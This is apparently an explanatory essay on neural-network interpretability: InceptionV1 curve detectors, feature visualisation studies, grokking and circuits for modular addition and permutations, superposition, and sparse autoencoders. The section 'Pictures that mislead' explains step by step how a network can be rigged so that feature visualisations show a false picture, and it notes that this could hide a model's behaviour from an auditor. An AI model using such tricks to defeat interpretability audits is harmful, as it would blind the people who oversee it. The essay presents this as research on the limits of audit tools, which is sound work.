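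Strong activations are rare, though. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. To judge how much these cases matter, the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, so an activation of 500 once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total.

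The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. To check, they split the neuron's total for an image into contributions from the neurons in the previous layer, each an activation times a weight, and synthesised a picture from them. The pictures often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. But these pictures are built from the network's own features, many of which are curved, so they might make a hint of a curve look more definite than it is. I think the 45% is the weakest part of the case.

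Experiments with drawn curves avoided this difficulty because the researchers knew exactly what was in each image. Simple drawings raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. Straight lines produced only a weak response in a narrow range of orientations. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded off a sharp angle. When they rotated a photograph that activated one of the neurons, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

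In the same drawings, barely visible changes to a curve sometimes altered the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Someone who knows that neuron 379 detects curves at a certain angle will therefore predict its activation roughly correctly for nearly all drawings, but can be badly wrong about a particular one.

How well a neuron fits a description also depends on its layer. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that whether to call it a curve detector or a tilted-circle detector is a judgement call.

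### How edges become curves

The network builds its curve detectors over several layers. Edge detectors feed detectors for lines and very small curves, which feed the early curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. The full curve detectors in mixed3b get their input mainly from the early curve detectors and line detectors.

A simplified detector for arches (upside-down U shapes) shows how such weights can work. Suppose the previous layer has neurons for rising, level and falling lines, each with an activation of 10 wherever its line occurs. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. So the detector has a weight of 1 on rising lines at the left, level lines in the middle and falling lines at the right. It has a weight of −1 on falling lines at the left and rising lines at the right, and its constant is −15.

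- An arch gives 10 + 10 + 10 − 15 = 15.
- An arch with its right third missing gives 10 + 10 − 15 = 5.
- A straight level line gives 10 − 15 = −5, which becomes zero.
- A bowl, the opposite of an arch, gives −10 + 10 − 10 − 15 = −25, which also becomes zero.

The weights in InceptionV1 have much the same pattern. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full detector. If both prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The full detector therefore responds when there are short pieces of suitable curve all along the arc. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. These negative weights are a likely reason that the full detectors don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, even though the early detectors respond to them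 weakly.

The weights for the ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of each other. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but this symmetry cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. Someone who understands one curve detector only needs to check that the others work the same way at different angles, and the same is true for the families of line and edge detectors below them.

Some circuits for whole objects are readable too. Olah and colleagues describe one that recognises dogs' heads over four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, and each pathway suppresses the other. Neurons at the end of the circuit respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that gradient descent had produced this arrangement, since detecting a loose mixture of eyes, fur and snout in any position would have been simpler.

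### Curve detectors written by hand

Lillicrap and Kording's test of understanding was whether people could write a network directly, without training it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) applied this test to the curve detectors. They set the weights by hand, without copying the trained values, using their account of how edges become lines and lines become curves. On drawn curves with many radii and orientations, the handmade neurons' activations were close to those of the trained neurons. The handmade version was less robust to differences in colour and texture.

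Building working detectors from an explanation is much stronger evidence for it than its plausibility alone. The explanation had to be complete enough to build from, and a mistake in it would probably have produced a detector that didn't work. The result also answers part of Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compressibility, because a description of curve detection that a person can hold in mind was enough to generate tens of thousands of working weights.

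The curve detectors are, however, unusually easy to interpret. A curve has a short geometric description, and rotational symmetry lets people reuse that description for each orientation. No similar principle covers the facts about balloons or dog breeds that later layers must store. The ten neurons are less than 1% of the 1,056 in the first five layers of InceptionV1, and the team spent only a few minutes on each of many of the others. Nobody has written a complete object-recognition network from what the team learned.

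Even the curve circuit is not fully explained. Olah and colleagues mention many small weights whose role they don't understand. The detectors also respond to short lines that stick out from a curve like the teeth of a comb, and *Curve Detectors* lists three possible reasons without choosing one. The detectors may respond this way because real curves often have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the markings on a clock face. The response may instead help to detect fur, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit.

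The handmade detectors also don't explain why training produced curve detectors. The researchers deliberately set the weights to detect curves, whereas gradient descent adjusted the original network's weights using only the errors in its predictions of object labels. A full explanation would have to show why training on those photographs and labels produces curve detectors.

### What the years of study added

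In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights, and in the middle of that year he noticed that the curve neurons formed a family. The team estimated that understanding them would take a week, but it took months, and the results filled several articles. Olah had earlier spent about three years trying to understand networks, with many false starts, such as work on very small networks.

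The team knew how gradient descent works, but they could not tell from this that InceptionV1 would contain curve detectors. Over this time, they became familiar with the learned features, which is the half of the familiarity hypothesis that had been missing for neural networks.

Curves were an easy start because people already had the concept, and biologists had found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. High-low frequency detectors are a better example of something that became familiar through study. They respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and a smooth, blurry area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which one would expect in any visual system. These neurons confused the researchers until they saw that a sharp object in front of an out-of-focus background produces this pattern. They then found the neurons simple,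 and useful for detecting where an object ends.

Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Someone who has studied InceptionV1 therefore has a good idea of what to look for in the early layers of another image network. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal because they hadn't compared the circuits in detail, and it covers only a few simple features.

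*Curve Detectors* reports that the team understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. The team then spent months confirming this first impression, finding how the circuit produced the result, and learning about exceptions. This is a good reason not to estimate how hard a whole network is to understand by multiplying the time spent on ten neurons, although the first glance might have been less accurate for a neuron that detects something less familiar.

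Understanding the features has been less useful for designing networks. Olah noted that InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there could improve how well the network recognizes shape. But he said others got much better results by adding layers and trying a dozen changes without knowing what the neurons did.

### Neurons with several meanings

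Many neurons are hard to interpret even after a long investigation because they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 in a later layer, mixed4e, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images synthesised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the neuron doesn't seem to detect a subtle property they share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

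Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can adjust or interpret those connections separately.

One explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and each feature activates two of them. For example, dogs activate A and B, and cars activate A and C. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron responds to three of them. If only A and C are active, the picture contains a car. But if all four are active, the picture could contain the features for AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

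Researchers call this *superposition*, and Olah and colleagues found what looks like an instance of it. The car neuron with the wheels and windows responds only to cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart. The researchers think it frees neurons for other uses and causes few problems as long as dogs and cars don't appear in the same picture.

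Superposition also affects the curve detectors. The ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations they cover. *Curve Detectors* partly explained these gaps by pointing to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which can find features spread over several neurons, and found more curve detectors whose preferred orientations lay in the gaps. Tests with drawn curves, modelled on the 2020 tests, showed that these detectors respond to orientations between those of the known neurons.

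So the most carefully studied family of neurons in the network had missing members, and studying the ten neurons further could not have revealed them. The original description of each neuron is still correct, but a list of neurons is not necessarily a list of features. This is also a problem for experiments that test interpretability one neuron at a time.

### Testing the pictures on people

The researchers who synthesised images for InceptionV1's neurons also judged what the images showed. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests whether such images help other people predict what the network will do.

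Participants saw reference images that activated one of InceptionV1's feature maps very strongly or very weakly. They then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so a guess would be right half the time. The references were synthesised images in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. The first experiment had 10 participants.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
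|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% (± 2) |
| Synthesised images | 82% (± 4) |
| None | close to 50% |

Synthesised images clearly helped participants, but ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant as a baseline, helped more. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage held in most layers. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthesised image.

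Photographs may have done better partly because the two new images were also photographs, so participants could match them by general appearance. That advantage is fair if the goal is to predict how a network handles photographs, but the result doesn't show that photographs are better for finding out *why* a neuron responds. For example, someone who believed that neuron 379 detects clocks would do well in this experiment whenever the right answer was a clock.

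The task was also easy by design. Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from the extremes of activation to measure how much the images could help at most. Most photographs activate a feature map moderately or not at all, and the 92% figure is weak evidence about those.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, compared people who had experience with feature visualisation, or at least with convolutional networks, to people who had none. The studies of trees and linear models had lacked this comparison. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, and matching pictures relies on eyesight and general knowledge that everybody has. Still, if long experience with a kind of model were what made it interpretable, it should have helped at least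 a little in this task. The experts knew about networks in general, though, and had not spent months studying the feature maps in the test, as Olah's team had with the curve neurons.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether researchers publish only the neurons with the clearest pictures. Participants did slightly better on feature maps the team had chosen for being interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This makes it less likely that the published examples are a misleading selection, at least for strong activations.

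### Pictures that mislead

A synthesised image shows what activates a neuron most, but the network may process such images quite differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) demonstrated this by altering networks so that the synthesised images became misleading while the networks' behaviour on photographs barely changed.

They began with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier E whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. This is an easy distinction, because synthesis starts from noise and never looks much like a photograph. Three further units combine these outputs:

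B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number, say 1,000. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers. During synthesis, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Anyone who visualises A gets a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, giving each one another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time. With a slight change, the circuit could produce any picture, including the *Mona Lisa*.

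A second method needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units with constants so negative that synthesised images could activate them but photographs could not. In another network, ResNet-50, this made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relied on feature visualisation.

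Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1 before Olah's team studied it, so a further test by Geirhos and colleagues, on normal networks, is more relevant here. If a synthesised picture for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two in each layer, taking the similarity between different photographs of the same class as the highest they could expect. They found that networks process synthesised images largely along different paths from photographs. They also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, and never for a network about which nothing else is known.

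This undermines the synthesised images as evidence for the curve detectors, but not the photographs, the drawn curves or the handmade circuit, which don't depend on those images. If the team had relied on synthesised images alone, the label "curve detector" would have been a guess. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 are in roughly that position, with a synthesised image and some photographs but no handmade circuit.

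### Whether stronger networks are easier to read

Olah once expected models to become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they grew stronger. (Another researcher wrote this view down after talking to him, and Olah called the account pretty accurate.) Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and represent only muddled versions of them. As capacity grows, the concepts become clearer, and Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He thought this trend would continue until models reached about human level, after which they would use concepts that are precise but alien to people.

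Some later work fits the middle of this curve. Members of the team studied CLIP, a larger network that learned to match images with captions, and found neurons that respond to quite abstract concepts. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". CLIP can also often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a neuron for the city or a computation that combined, say, "California" with "city".

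*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) made a more systematic comparison, measuring how well people could interpret nine image networks with the two most common methods for explaining units. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the networks easier to interpret, and the latest generation even seemed less interpretable than older ones.

This counts against the rise that Olah expected, though size is only a rough measure of strength. A curve that falls, rises and falls again can fit almost any result unless someone specifies beforehand where it turns. For example, someone could explain this result by saying that the newest networks had already passed the peak and entered the second decline. It is also hard to say where "about human level" lies for a network that only recognises pictures.

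Olah's expectation and the experiment might also be about different things, since Olah was talking about how clear a model's concepts are and the experiment tested how well people could interpret individual units. A network with clearer concepts could still have less readable units if it spreads each concept over more of them. The curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in the gaps show that a concept can be spread over several units even in InceptionV1. To find out whether such spreading explains the results for newer networks, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units.

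## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers have trained small networks on modular addition and tried to explain them completely. They chose this task because people know the right answer for every input and several ways to calculate it, which makes it easier to tell when an explanation is finished. This is hard to tell for InceptionV1, because nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising dogs in photographs.

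Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because 10 + 5 = 15, and 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

The networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol. If the letters A to G stand for 0 to 6, the sum above becomes F ∘ E = C, and nothing in the data shows that F comes after E. The possible sums form a table with p rows and p columns. Researchers train the network on some of the entries and test it on the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared this to solving a Sudoku puzzle. They also noted that adding modulo 96 and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with the symbols renamed. Someone with only the network could not tell which of the two it was doing. Wentworth made a similar argument about the sprinkler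 diagram.

### Memorising first, generalising much later

Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. In under 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of the training entries right. On the other half it improved little until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all the entries right. They gave the name *grokking* to this late jump from memorising to generalising.

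The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, multiplying permutations, networks trained on about 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalise for each further 1% the researchers removed. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to the training. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised, even with 95% of the entries.

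Grokking, where a model generalises long after it has fitted its training data, also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. A kernel machine can also learn modular addition.

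### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of one of these networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that added modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

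The network first looks up an embedding for each symbol, a list of 128 numbers learned in training. An attention layer then combines the embeddings of a and b in proportions that can depend on the symbols. The result passes through 512 hidden units with ReLU activations. The output layer then scores each candidate answer c, and the network picks the one with the highest score.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network computes these scores with trigonometry. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/p.

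1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. The attention layer and hidden units combine them with two school identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

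A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns, so the best c is a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p. The network doesn't have to divide by p to find the remainder, because adding p to a number brings it back to the same point on the circle.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. At frequency 1, the embedding gives (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (up to rounding), which is where the number 2 sits on the circle. The scores are:

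| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the answer 2 the highest score, but the answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Frequency 2 arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so it has different runners-up, and adding the two frequencies' scores widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network needs several circles because one circle also gives high scores to the answer's neighbours. With p = 113 and only frequency 1, the neighbours would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a little noise could change the result. The network uses frequencies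 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours −1.97.

### Fitting the formula and removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues noticed the waves before they knew their function. They split the embedding into frequencies, much as a sound can be split into pure tones, and found that it used only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six.

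They then fitted the formula to the network's output. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores. When they substituted this sum for the real scores, the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% was not reducing the error. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of each unit's variance. Replacing those units with their expressions raised the error by 3% and changed no answers.

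A network might contain a pattern that it doesn't use, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing parts. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the error, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five cut the error by 70%. In the hidden layer, the five frequencies correspond to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each. Removing those ten directions raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

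This evidence is more complete than the evidence for most of InceptionV1's features because it covers the whole path from input to output. The 79 hidden units that didn't meet the 85% mark are a gap, but the gap seems harmless.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check the saved stages of training with two measures to see when the mechanism had formed. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its scores, so it falls as the trigonometric mechanism improves. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism.

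For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers, and the five frequencies did nothing useful. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed because memorised answers still interfered with the mechanism that was forming. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost the remaining memorised answers, and the error on unseen pairs dropped suddenly. Someone who watched only the test results would have thought the network had suddenly discovered the mechanism, although most of it had formed before the error dropped.

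Weight decay seems to drive the change. Once the training error is close to zero, training lowers the loss mainly by shrinking the weights, and the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, these networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who treat grokking as a competition between the two solutions. They predicted, and experiments then confirmed, that a network that has generalised can fall back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and that a late jump in test accuracy can stop at partial accuracy.

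Nobody can use the two measures to foresee a jump, because the frequencies to track aren't known until training has finished. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

### The pizza

The multiplications in step 2 matter because adding embeddings can't produce a product such as cos(wa)cos(wb). In a standard transformer, the attention layer can help with the multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with constant attention, which could only add the two embeddings in fixed proportions. These networks also learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

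Zhong and colleagues call the trigonometric method above the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*. The pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. With p = 7, the number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°, so their midpoint is at 231°, 0.90 from the centre (the circle has radius 1). All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre. There are seven such lines, one for each answer, and they divide the disc into slices. The network only has to identify the line that contains the midpoint. This takes absolute values instead of products, and two hidden units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

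The pizza fails when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The numbers 3 and 6 also add up to 2 modulo 7, but their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where all the lines meet. As a result, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. For 3 and 6, this factor is 0.90 at frequency 2, so a second circle with that frequency makes up for the first circle's weak score.

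This extra factor distinguishes the two methods, because only the pizza method's score for the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in a network with constant attention and compared its scores to both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula explained 75%. Since a formula for the wrong method can explain that much, a high percentage is weak evidence for a formula until someone has tested the alternatives.

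The researchers also trained networks with attention between constant and standard. Those with more of the standard attention generally learned the clock and the rest generally learned the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two groups. Some networks appeared to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others, and a large number used neither. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and the researchers did not explain how those networks add.

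### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

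A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the circles can do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle, and the network combines the groups. For 5 + 4, frequency 1 gives positive scores only to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them only to 2, 5 and 6, so 2 is the only number in both groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough for the correct answer to score comfortably above the others. They found about that many in trained networks of several kinds, for both prime and composite p.

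Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They compared the inputs to the hidden units in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the units of any one frequency, these inputs formed the same flat disc in both networks, as they would if each network had added the two embeddings. In both networks, the units were also most active when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the pizza.

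The question remains partly open because the networks' outputs did differ. On a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends entirely on the difference between a and b, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Two networks might start from the same disc but process it differently.

The researchers disagree mainly about step 2. They all accept that these networks use sines and cosines at a few frequencies and that the scores peak where the waves line up. Nanda and colleagues describe the hidden units with products of sines and cosines, while McCracken and colleagues find plain sums going into the first layer of units. Those descriptions may be compatible, since putting a sum through the hinge produces something close to products of its terms. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends partly on how much detail we count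 as part of an algorithm.

### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Researchers disagreed more sharply about permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects. To multiply two permutations, you carry out one and then the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the multiplication table has 14,400 entries. Networks with one hidden layer can learn this table, and they also grok.

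In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the trigonometric account to this case. A matrix, which is a square grid of numbers, can represent each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest left the error unchanged.

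In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. The values going into nearly every hidden unit fell into a few distinct groups, which they explained with a method that needs no matrix multiplication.

Suppose the five objects are cards, and a unit has to check whether the combined rearrangement moves the card in position 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves that card to some position m. The second moves the card in position n to position 5. The card from position 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when m = n. The unit can add −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on m and subtract the corresponding number for n, so the total is zero when m = n. If the unit is active, that card didn't go to position 5. A second unit with the signs reversed covers the cases where the total is negative. There are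 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and together their results identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Removing the units that didn't fit the pattern didn't change the accuracy of 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs had no effect. Replacing the hinge with an absolute value, which should help if the units detect zero, made the error much smaller. They couldn't find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, and argued that most of the evidence for it fitted their own account equally well.

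Two teams had studied a network with a single hidden layer on a task that mathematicians understand completely, and both had support from experiments. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had correctly described single units but had missed how the units work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, as a shuffle rearranges cards. The units compare pairs of these vectors, which explains both the traces of matrices and the distinct groups of values. The account also explains why networks learn one family of matrices much more often than another of the same size, because a complete circuit needs only 25 units for the common family but 100 for the rare one.

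Wu and colleagues doubted that interventions such as sign reversals could distinguish between the accounts. They repeated the interventions on a network that Stander and colleagues' account could not fit, and got similar results. They wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail, so they turned each explanation into a proof.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to assess its accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly and is so symmetrical that checking one pair checks them all. They calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the idealised network scores the correct answer above every other answer by more than that difference, the real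 network must also be right.

On 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for roughly half it guaranteed nothing. Many in that half deviated from the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The account by Stander and colleagues gave no guarantee for any network. That is only weak evidence against it, because an informal explanation can be turned into a proof in different ways, and a better proof might have given a guarantee.

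The failures are perhaps the most useful result. All 100 networks have the properties that the earlier teams described, so without the proofs it would have been easy to believe that the new explanation covered them all.

### A familiar method with an unexpected solution

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 227,000 weights, far too many for a person to work through. Gradient descent set them, as it does in much larger networks that nobody can explain. Yet a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly everything this network does, so gradient descent doesn't always produce an opaque model.

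Knowing the algorithm did little to reveal those features. Nobody had programmed circles into the network, and the researchers recognised the waves because they knew the mathematics of the task. They used trigonometry and Fourier analysis, which are much older than neural networks, and needed group theory for permutations.

People knew what function the network computes because they had chosen it in advance. This is unusual, since with a network that recognises objects, the function is part of what people want to find out. Modular addition also has a short rule, unlike the facts about balloons that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, so a compact explanation was at least possible. The task can even pass their test of building a network without training. McCracken and colleagues cite Gromov, who constructed a solution for a simpler type of network with one hidden layer.

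Researchers only partly understand why training produced these features. Weight decay helps explain why the network stopped memorising, but not why it learned the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same permutation task learn different matrices, in different numbers and orders, depending on their random starting weights. An explanation of one network therefore suggests what to look for in another, but researchers still have to check each one. Checking matters even more for other kinds of network. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" with the same base-ten mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, although counting around a circle of twelve months would seem the obvious method.

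## Large language models

Researchers studying modular addition knew the right answer to every input. A large language model has a much broader task, predicting how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nobody can write down the function for this task in advance, because the next word may depend on grammar, chemistry or Spanish history.

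Most large language models are transformers, with the same kinds of parts as the small addition network. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and blocks of hidden units process it at each token. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have therefore looked for something easier to interpret than individual neurons.

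### More features than neurons

As with the image network, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) points out that large language models contain information about even little-known people, and presumably about more of them than the models have neurons, so each person could not have a separate neuron.

A two-dimensional drawing shows how features can share neurons. If a layer has two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative, each state of the layer is a point, with one activation plotted horizontally and the other vertically. Each feature is an arrow from the centre, and a stronger feature moves the point further in the direction of its arrow. If there are only two features, their arrows can be at right angles, so that neither feature affects the reading of the other.

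Five features can be represented by five arrows of length 1, evenly spaced in a circle with 72° between neighbours. The arrow for "law" points to the right, the next one up is "dogs" and the next one down is "cars". Later layers read a feature by multiplying the point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the feature's arrow and adding the products. If only law is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 for law, 0.31 for dogs and cars, and −0.81 for the other two. A unit that subtracts 0.31 from a reading and replaces negative results with zero gives 0.69 for law and 0 for the other four.

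This fails when dogs and cars are active together. Their arrows add up to a point 0.62 to the right of the centre, which gives a reading of 0.62 for law and only 0.19 each for dogs and cars. After the subtraction, only law is left, even though it isn't in the text.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two neurons and then recover them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept two of them, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as in the drawing above. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more arrows at nearly right angles than it has neurons, so the interference is milder than in the drawing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says that superposition lets a model represent more concepts with limited computing power. Making models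 bigger may not get rid of it, since Elhage and colleagues think even arbitrarily large models can have many of their features in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders and k-means

If features are arrows, researchers have to find the arrows. They can run a language model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one layer, and train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. This small network rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary:

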